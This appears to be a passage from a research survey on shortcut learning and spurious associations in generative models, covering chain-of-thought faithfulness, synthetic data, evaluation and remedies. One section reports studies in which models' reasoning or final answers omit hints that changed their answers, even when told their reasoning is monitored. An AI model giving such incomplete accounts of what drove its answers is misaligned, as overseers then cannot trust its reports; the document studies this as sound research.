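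Later work found that training a model on its own behaviour can partly replace the expert. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), models that treated their own actions as the expert's got stuck on a wrong conclusion about the hidden facts, and training them on their own behaviour prevented this. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) used a padlock with 15 switches, where ten settings of the code stayed the same in every game and five changed. The experts in the recordings knew the whole code, so a model trained on those recordings predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too.

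The researchers then retrained the model on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions and the real results, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the missing part of the code.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same error affects chatbots. If a model generates a guess that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, it then has to continue a text that names Maxwell as the author, and it may add further claims based on that guess. They did not test this in a large language model.

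Errors in a model's earlier answers can make its later answers less accurate. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, and this affected larger models too. The reason may be that, in the training text, a page with many mistakes is likely to contain more. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

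That protection may not extend to other tasks. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into the conversation history as if the model had given them. On 43 spatial problems, accuracy fell by 37% on average for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini could reason first. On controversial questions, the models normally changed sides less than 5% of the time. They switched in 28% of cases when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it appeared as the user's view.

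These results fit the explanation that models treat their earlier words as evidence, but they don't prove it. A model may also repeat an answer just because repetition continues the pattern of the conversation.

### Explanations that leave out the shortcut

A written explanation could help a reader notice a shortcut only if it mentions the shortcut, and training often gives a model no reason to mention it. In one experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Each prompt included a hint, and 75% of the hints were correct. The model increasingly followed the hints, including wrong ones, but its written reasoning rarely mentioned them. The small transformers that learned to skip a written step in modular arithmetic had a similar gap between their written reasoning and their answers.

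Researchers usually measure this gap by adding a hint to a question and, if the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this approach in 2023. Their prompts included misleading cues, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from an authority. The cues changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

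Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The share of these changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

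A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

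The exact percentages depend on the scoring method. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that stated the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance.

Whether a model acknowledges a cue also depends on where the cue appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. When an answer matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to say in their reasoning that they had adapted it if the information came from a tool. They were also less likely to say so if they had to infer the preference instead of reading a summary.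 Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference.

Some of those answers may have matched the user's preference by chance. Each question had two opposing sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers took the preferred one. A model that picked a side at random would match the preference half the time and would have no influence to acknowledge. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they could not rule out chance matches for individual answers.

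*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and can mention the hint in a final check without having used it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) used a more direct method on a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, measuring whether each step changed the probability of the final result. The reasoning typically contained at least one step that made a lasting difference when no hint was given, but mostly contained none when there was a hint. This suggests that the hint had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began.

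The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models answering ordinary questions sometimes gave explanations that hid a systematic bias or used plainly illogical steps. Reasoning models also did this, but less often than others.

### Associations that pass through synthetic data

Developers often train new models on the outputs of existing ones, for instance when privacy rules limit the use of patients' scans. The new model can then learn a spurious association from the generator without training on the original data.

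In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 features of breast MRI scans and patients, and identified magnetic field strength and image orientation as two strong sources of spurious associations. Suppose a hypothetical archive has 1,000 tumour scans, 900 from a scanner with a strong magnetic field and 100 from one with a weak field. An accurate generator will reproduce these proportions, so a classifier trained on its images could use the scanner as a shortcut, just as one trained on the original scans could.

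The association can also become stronger. Many generators have a setting that favours typical outputs over unusual ones. If this setting squares the odds, the ratio of strong to weak scanners in generated tumour scans rises from 9:1 to 81:1, leaving only about 12 weak-scanner images in every 1,000. A second generator, trained on those images and used with the same setting, would produce fewer than one in every 1,000. The images could all look realistic, but a classifier trained on them would have almost no examples that contradict the shortcut.

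Direct measurements of this whole process in medical imaging appear to be rare. The closest evidence comes from text. Proebsting and Poliak had language models write sentence pairs, which contained stronger clues to their labels than the pairs crowd workers wrote. A classifier trained on the generated pairs learned to use those clues. Ortega and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a language model's text is added to its own training data, where it would only confirm the model's errors.

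Synthetic data can also weaken an association if the developer knows what to change. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) keeps the medically important part of each image and uses a diffusion model to redraw the rest to resemble images from the hospital where the classifier will be used. Classifiers trained with these images did better in the new setting, including on skin lesions and chest X-rays. The risk therefore comes from not checking which associations the synthetic data contain.

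### What quality scores miss

The standard score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the average and spread of visual features in generated images with those in real ones. Fu and colleagues found that FID correlated only weakly with the rate of counting errors but strongly with other failures, such as badly deformed fingers. A clean picture of a six-fingered hand has nearly the same features as a picture of a normal hand, so it hardly affects the score.

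In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared generated images with real photographs on 32,000 visual concepts instead of using a single score. They generated the images from the photographs' captions and measured how strongly each concept appeared in each set. The four generators they tested, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, produced too few bird feeders and DVDs and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

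Even this detailed comparison can miss a shortcut, because it examines each concept separately. In the cow table, each animal and each background appears in 500 of the 1,000 photographs. A generator that puts every cow on grass and every camel on sand would have the same totals, but it would produce none of the unusual combinations found in 100 of the photographs. Only a count of animals and backgrounds together would reveal this.

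Fluency is a poor guide to whether generated text is correct. A sentence that follows a common association is easy to predict and therefore reads naturally. Asking the model again doesn't help much, since the same association tends to produce the same answer each time. Answers within a conversation may also be consistent only because the model has built on its first mistake.

### Tests that can reveal a shortcut

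The most direct way to test for a shortcut is to change the suspected cue, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. In the question about Sarita Adve, a researcher could delete the words "computer scientist". For an image generator, they could change one word of the prompt and start from the same random noise. The hint experiments use this method.

The comparison needs a baseline, because a model may give different answers to the same question. If 10% of its answers change when the prompt stays the same, a rate of 12% after an edit is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. The edit may also change more than the researcher intended, and the test covers only the cues researchers thought to try.

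Analysing only correct answers can also hide the effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) warns against this because it removes the cases in which a model followed a wrong cue. In a small sample, DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the wrong cue in all 12 cases with one wording of the prompt and in none of four with another. A model that passes with one wording may therefore fail with another.

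Researchers can also test for shortcuts by asking a model for rare combinations, such as a butterfly in a beehive, or a pink 4 when the model has mostly seen cyan ones. This separates the core feature from the features that usually appear with it, and researchers can do it without knowing how the model works. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on a shortcut or the unusual request may simply be more difficult. Comparing the results with those from equally complex requests for ordinary combinations helps to distinguish the two explanations.

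The model used to grade generated images can be unreliable. Fu and colleagues counted simple shapes with a specially trained network that was more than 99.9% accurate, but they note that GPT-4o struggled to count the fingers in a clear picture of a hand. A grader that defaults to five fingers may have the same shortcut as the generator. Generated test images are cheap, but the image generator may add spurious associations of its own. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 3,880 images from Stable Diffusion, costing about $310, to check 194 suspected associations in models that answer questions about pictures.

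Results by subgroup show whether errors fall mainly on cases that contradict an association. In the biography experiment, researchers could report accuracy separately for people whose birthplace doesn't match their surname. For synthetic scans, they could count tumours for each type of scanner and have doctors check images from each group. Won and colleagues published versions of their MRI data with and without the spurious associations, which makes such comparisons possible for classifiers.

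This requires labels for the groups, and the important groups are often small. If two of 20 outputs in a group are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Generating more outputs narrows the range, but there may be no more real patients from a rare group to compare them with. Researchers also have to decide which group proportions are right for their purpose, since those in the hospital archive would be wrong for training a classifier that has to work on any scanner.

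## Which remedies work, and what do they assume?

To remove a shortcut, a developer usually has to supply information from outside the training data, because the data alone are often not enough to tell which associations are causal. The most demanding remedies need a complete causal graph. Others need labels for the problematic attribute, or only need the developer to suspect which cue a language model is following.

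### With a known causal graph

In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) build a generator that follows a given causal graph. They replace each equation in the structural causal model with a trained function, or mechanism. One of their datasets contains handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter. Thickness affects brightness, and both affect the image.

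Suppose that the mechanism for brightness is 20 + 40 · thickness + noise (the numbers are invented), and that one digit has thickness 2 and brightness 130. The model works out how this digit would look with thickness 3 in three steps:

1. Infer the noise. The formula gives 100 without noise, so the noise for brightness is 30. An encoder network does the same for the image, whose noise covers everything else about the handwriting.
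2. Change the variable. Thickness becomes 3.
3. Regenerate. Brightness becomes 20 + 120 + 30 = 170, and the model redraws the image with the new values and the old noise.

If we set the brightness instead, the thickness stays at 2, because brightness does not affect it. An ordinary generator asked for a brighter digit would tend to draw a thicker one too.

The hard part is inferring the noise. For a single number such as brightness, the model can use an invertible function and calculate the noise exactly. This is expensive for images, so Pawlowski and colleagues also describe a mechanism based on a variational autoencoder. In its simplest form,

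new image = old image + μ(z, new causes) − μ(z, old causes),

where z stands for the hidden variables that the encoder infers and μ is the decoder's average image. The model adds only the predicted difference, so the new image keeps fine details that the decoder would have blurred.

Pawlowski and colleagues applied the method to the digits and to brain scans. They assume that the graph is complete and correct, that the data record every variable in it, and that there are no hidden common causes. Training cannot show whether the graph is correct, because a model with the arrow between thickness and brightness reversed could fit the digits equally well.

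Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, use a much simpler graph to produce training images for a classifier. Separate networks generate an object's shape as a mask m, its texture f and a background b, and a fixed formula combines them:

image = m · f + (1 − m) · b.

During training, all three networks receive the same class label. Afterwards each can receive a different one, which produces pictures such as an ostrich-shaped object with the texture of a strawberry in a diving scene. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations. An ordinary variational autoencoder can't combine features this way. Sauer and Geiger found that it could not draw a green zero if every zero in its training data was red.

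They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and counterfactual images, with separate outputs for shape, texture and background, so that each output learned to ignore the other two features. They report that accuracy improved under distribution shift and dropped slightly on ordinary images.

The separation into shape, texture and background relied on design choices as well as data. Sauer and Geiger fixed the structure by hand, assumed one main object per picture, and started from two pretrained networks, an image generator and a network that finds the most prominent object. The object-finding network sometimes included parts of trees in the mask for an elephant, so a tool meant to remove spurious associations could introduce one. Fine-tuning the generator reduced this problem.

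### Measuring the quality of a counterfactual image

No photograph exists of what would have happened, so researchers can't compare a counterfactual image of a real scene with the truth. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive three measures from properties that every correct counterfactual must have:

- Composition: if no attribute changes, the model should return the original image.
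- Reversibility: if an attribute changes and then changes back, the original image should return.
- Effectiveness: after a change, a separate classifier should detect the new value.

A model that always returns the original image is useless but gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. Effectiveness scores can also mislead because they come from classifiers trained on the observed data, according to *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024). If most bald people in those data are men, a baldness classifier may respond to signs of being male and give the wrong edit a high score. The benchmark therefore also measures realism and minimality (whether the edit left everything else unchanged).

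A model can satisfy all three properties and still be wrong. For example, scans from hospital A might have an average brightness of 50 and scans from hospital B an average of 60, with the same symmetric spread. One scan from A has a brightness of 51. Its counterfactual brightness at B could be 61 if scans that are brighter than average at A would also be brighter than average at B, or 59 if B's scanner reverses such differences. Both mechanisms fit the data, return the original scan when nothing changes, can be undone, and produce a scan that looks like one from B. Monteiro and colleagues accept that counterfactuals from flexible models are unidentifiable in general, and use the measures to compare models.

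*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) compares several methods on celebrity portraits with four attributes: young, male, no beard and bald. In its causal graph, youth and gender affect beards and baldness. The benchmark flips each attribute in each of 19,962 test portraits, and a causal model is used to determine which other attributes should change. Only two methods scored above 0.4 for effectiveness (F1, maximum 1) on every attribute, and both use a frozen, pretrained Stable Diffusion model. The older deep causal models, which learn to generate images from the portrait dataset, did not reach that modest level.

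Every method had to make the same set of changes, so the benchmark mostly tests how well a generator can draw them and doesn't test whether the causal graph is right.

### With labelled attributes but no full graph

Reweighting needs less knowledge. It gives each training example the weight

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute),

so that unusual combinations count for more. In the cow table, half of the animals are cows, but 90% of the animals on grass are. A cow on grass therefore gets the weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a cow on sand gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 450 photographs of cows on grass then count as 250, and so do the 50 photographs of cows on sand. The same happens with the camels, so animal and background become independent.

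The drawback is that 100 unusual photographs carry half of the total weight. The weighted collection is only as informative as about 360 equally weighted photographs, according to the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw².

A generator trained on the weighted data and prompted for a cow would show grass half the time. This is the correct result under do(cow) unless the animal causes the background, so the user must still know that the association is spurious.

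Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, apply such weights to a diffusion model that someone has already trained. Their method, DR-Diff, avoids training a new model from scratch for every change in the desired proportions. DR-Diff continues training but replaces the usual target, the added noise ε, with

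e + η · w · (ε − e),

where e is the existing model's prediction and η is a step size. If the existing model is already right on average, the correction averages out to zero, even if the weights are wrong. If the model is wrong, the new target multiplies its average error by 1 − ηw, which makes the error smaller as long as ηw is between 0 and 2. Sakurai and Yamanishi prove on this basis that the expected error under the desired proportions cannot rise if η is below 2 divided by the largest weight.

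The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that fits the new target exactly, and under those conditions it gives no reason to prefer the correct weights. With η = 1, a weight of 1 restores ordinary noise prediction and removes all the error, while a weight of 1.9, the cap that Sakurai and Yamanishi use, removes only a tenth of it. Any benefit from the weights must therefore come from how a limited network divides its capacity between common and rare cases.

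Their experiments provide some evidence of this benefit. They requested rare combinations from models trained on two synthetic datasets and measured the distance between the generated and true distributions. The table shows median distances, and lower is better.

| Method | Clusters | Ten-dimensional spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.734 | 4.785 |
| Existing model with stronger guidance | 1.555 | 4.080 |
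| Weighted training from scratch | 0.698 | 3.770 |
| DR-Diff | 0.719 | 3.661 |

DR-Diff matched weighted training after 40 extra epochs (passes through the data), compared with 100 to 200 for training from scratch. On the clusters, where the existing model was already good, neither method helped much. Guidance, a common setting that strengthens the influence of the request, doubled the distance on the clusters because it pulled samples towards common combinations. Sakurai and Yamanishi also tried random weights between 0 and 1.9, which reduced the distance on the spiral by about 8%, compared with 23% for the estimated weights.

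DR-Diff also generated extra training data for a classifier that predicts who will pass the bar exam. The original classifier wrongly predicted a pass for 89.7% of the white students who failed but only 38.5% of the non-white students who failed. DR-Diff reduced this gap from 51 to 44 points, and overall accuracy fell from 91.1% to 90.7%. Duplicating the misclassified examples instead reduced the gap more, to 31 points, with an accuracy of 90.2%. In a test on toxic comments, duplication widened the corresponding gap and DR-Diff narrowed it. These results come from single runs on tables and text embeddings, and the method has not been tested on images.

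DR-Diff assumes that the recorded attributes account for every common cause of the label and the output, and that every combination of label and attribute is possible. If no cow ever stood on sand, calculating the weight for that combination would require dividing by zero. The extra loss term of Gaudi and colleagues also needs labelled attributes, and it worked much less well for missing combinations than for rare ones.

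*Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes essentially the same assumptions for text. In natural language inference, the premise may affect which labels appear with it. The paper's training objective approximates a world in which every premise is equally likely to come with each label, in one version by generating the missing hypotheses. This improved accuracy on a hard inference test by a relative 2.9% and left ordinary accuracy about the same. Chroma-VAE can sometimes isolate a shortcut without labels for it, but only if the shortcut takes little information to encode.

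### Replacing familiar events with letters

A language model may answer a logic question from what it knows about the events instead of from the stated premises. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove this cue by renaming the events. They use GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each question, turning "husbands set the alarm", for example, into a statement about a randomly chosen letter. They fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the rewritten questions and test it on questions rewritten in the same way.

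These are the accuracies on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false deduction problems, when the model gives only an answer:

| Fine-tuning | Plausible events | Implausible events | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 100 examples | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| Letters, 100 examples | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Original wording, 90% of the data | 100.0% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| Letters, 90% of the data | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

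With the original wording, more examples did not improve performance on implausible events, so a shortage of data was not the problem. Gui and Ji report that renaming lowers performance on plausible events by at most 3%, but this table shows a drop of almost 11 points with 100 examples. The drop nearly disappears with the larger training set.

The evidence from CLadder, their other benchmark, is weaker. With 100 examples and written reasoning, renaming raised accuracy on implausible events from 68.9% to 78.0%. But with most of the data, the original wording did slightly better. Some of the superficial cues that Clarke and colleagues found in CLadder, such as the words "increase" and "decrease", could remain after the renaming.

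The method assumes that the right answer depends only on the logical structure of the question. This is true of a deduction exercise, but a doctor's question about a drug would lose most of its useful content if the drug's name were replaced with the letter K.

### Changing the gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to detect during training which examples teach a shortcut. They need a small validation set in which the right rule always holds. For each training example they compute two quantities:

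- A is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on the validation set. A low value means that learning from the example does little for the right rule or works against it.
- R is the share of the gradient that comes from the answer and not from the reasoning steps before it.

Their score is

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5),

and the example receives the weight exp(−3S) in training. The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples by removing the component along the validation gradient and halving the part that comes from the answer.

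In one of the three synthetic tasks, the model decides whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether a is at least 5. Averaged over the tasks, the method was 92.5% accurate, compared with 68.8% for standard training. On examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it was 87.9% accurate, compared with 19.4% for standard training. The method took about 2.5 times as long to train.

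These are the largest gains of any method here, but the evidence is limited. The network had only 3.2 million parameters. In 70% of the training examples the label followed the shortcut, so most labels were wrong where the two rules disagreed, and standard training would be expected to learn the shortcut. The 500 validation examples all followed the right rule, but none of the 11 competing methods trained on them directly, although that would have been an obvious alternative.

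The gradient edit is also hard to justify for some examples. If A is 0.2, the example's gradient has a small component in the direction that improves validation performance, and the edit removes that component.

### Averaging over edited prompts

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model is queried and leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, a model that grades solutions to mathematics problems may tend to agree with the user's opinion. The method creates one version of the prompt for each possible opinion ("I think this solution is correct", "incorrect" or "I'm unsure") and runs the model on each. It then takes a weighted average of the predicted probabilities, so the opinion in the original prompt has no effect on the result.

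Matton and colleagues prove that the best weight for each opinion is the probability that the opinion would have accompanied this solution in the training data, but they state that a user cannot in general work out these weights from the trained model and unlabelled test data.

An example with two possible opinions shows why. Suppose the model gives a solution a 90% chance of being correct when the opinion is favourable and 10% when it is unfavourable. In one possible training set, favourable opinions accompanied 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. In another, they accompanied 99% of correct solutions and 55% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the solution's content alone implies a 50% chance of being correct in the first case and 83% in the second. The model gives the same two answers in both cases, and no one could distinguish the cases using unlabelled test data in which opinions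 are unrelated to correctness.

Equal weights partly avoid the problem. Under the paper's assumptions, the opinion shifts the model's log odds by the same amount for every solution, so an average with fixed weights ranks the solutions correctly even though the probabilities are inaccurate. Another option is to estimate the weights from the probability the language model gives each version of the text. In theory, this works if the model has accurately learned the distribution of its training texts and the edits differ only in the opinion.

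To test the methods, Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six models with up to 12 billion parameters on data in which opinions usually agreed with the correct grade. They then tested the models with this association intact and reversed. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Association reversed | Association as in training |
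|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.961 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Weights from text probabilities | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.707 |

The last column shows the cost of removing a shortcut that still works. This is a poor trade if conditions never change.

The models in this table learned to predict every token of the training text. For models fine-tuned only on the answer, text probabilities were a less reliable guide, and equal weights did better than weights based on those probabilities (0.676 compared with 0.654). Retraining on balanced data did better still, at 0.791. Averaging can cancel the influence of an opinion, but it can't give a model the ability to check the mathematics if the shortcut kept it from learning how.

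Opinions also swayed the models before any fine-tuning. When the association was reversed, their average score was 0.113, and equal weights raised it to 0.609. The method therefore helps with shortcuts from ordinary training, as long as the user knows which cue to edit. Replacing an opinion is easy, but to change a person's gender in a biography, Matton and colleagues needed two more language models, one to rewrite the text and one to check it.

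### Broader data and larger models

A developer who doesn't know which shortcuts to expect can use more varied data or a larger model. Gui and Ji compare sufficiently varied data to a randomised experiment, because a cue that appears in enough different circumstances stops predicting the answer. This fits the results of Kang and colleagues, whose video models made far fewer errors on new combinations of objects after training on more combinations.

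The comparison is limited because experimenters assign the cue at random, whereas an association that holds in the world also holds in a large sample of it. For example, most cows in a billion more web photographs would probably still be on grass.

Using a larger model helped modestly in Gui and Ji's tests of two models from 2024. On PrOntoQA, accuracy was 22 points lower on implausible events than on plausible ones for GPT-4o-mini, and 18 points lower for the larger GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason step by step helped more, reducing the gaps to 13 and 6 points respectively.

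### Comparing the evidence and the costs

Researchers tested these remedies on different tasks, so comparing the sizes of their gains does not show which remedy works best. The tests also differ in how closely they resemble ordinary use.

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep structural causal model | Full graph, labels, no hidden common causes | Digits, brain scans, portraits | Expert knowledge and labelling |
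| Separate shape, texture and background | Fixed structure, pretrained networks | ImageNet | Slightly lower ordinary accuracy |
| DR-Diff | Labelled attributes, every combination possible | Synthetic data, tables, text embeddings | Additional training |
| Events replaced by letters | Answers that depend only on logic | A model with 3 billion parameters | Rewriting every question |
| Gradient-aware training | Examples that follow the right rule | A model with 3.2 million parameters | 2.5 times the training time |
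| Averaging over edits | The shortcut and its possible values | Six models with up to 12 billion parameters | Several queries per question |
| Broader data, larger models | No specific shortcut | Commercial models | Data and computing power |

For someone using an existing language model, averaging over edits has the best support, because it worked on several model families and needs no retraining. If the developer can still change the training data, balancing the data is simpler and sometimes more effective. Broadening the data is the only remedy in the table that can reduce shortcuts nobody has thought of, but it isn't guaranteed to reduce any particular shortcut.

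### Why causal generators remain small

The causal generators that Manduchi and colleagues and Komanduri and colleagues recommend are hard to use mainly because of the information they require. The celebrity portraits come with 40 labelled attributes, but the 2026 benchmark uses only four. Four variables allow 543 causal graphs without loops, and ten allow more than four quintillion. Photographs and text from the web rarely come with labels for all the relevant causes, and one cannot plausibly assume that such data have no hidden common causes.

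Komanduri and colleagues note that most methods for generating counterfactuals with known attributes do not scale to dozens of causal variables. One early diffusion-based method handles only two, a label and an image. Many of the datasets are correspondingly simple. One consists of 7,000 synthetic pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow.

Developers have little incentive to overcome these difficulties for general use, because a causal generator's advantage appears only in its answers about interventions and counterfactuals, not in the training loss.

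Recent work therefore attaches a small causal model to an existing large generator. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) does this with Stable Diffusion and labelled attributes. If a user makes a man in a portrait older, ordinary text-based editing may change only his apparent age, whereas the causal model can also predict a change in baldness. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also replaces the human expert with a model that processes both images and text. This model proposes a causal graph for each picture and suggests three interventions, and Stable Diffusion XL draws the results. The evaluation compares the edits with the proposed graph, so an error in the graph would not necessarily lower the score.

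This arrangement allows causal editing without training a large generator from scratch, but the generator keeps the associations it learned from its own data. Even if the causal model correctly specifies an old man without a beard, a generator that strongly associates old men with beards may still add a beard.
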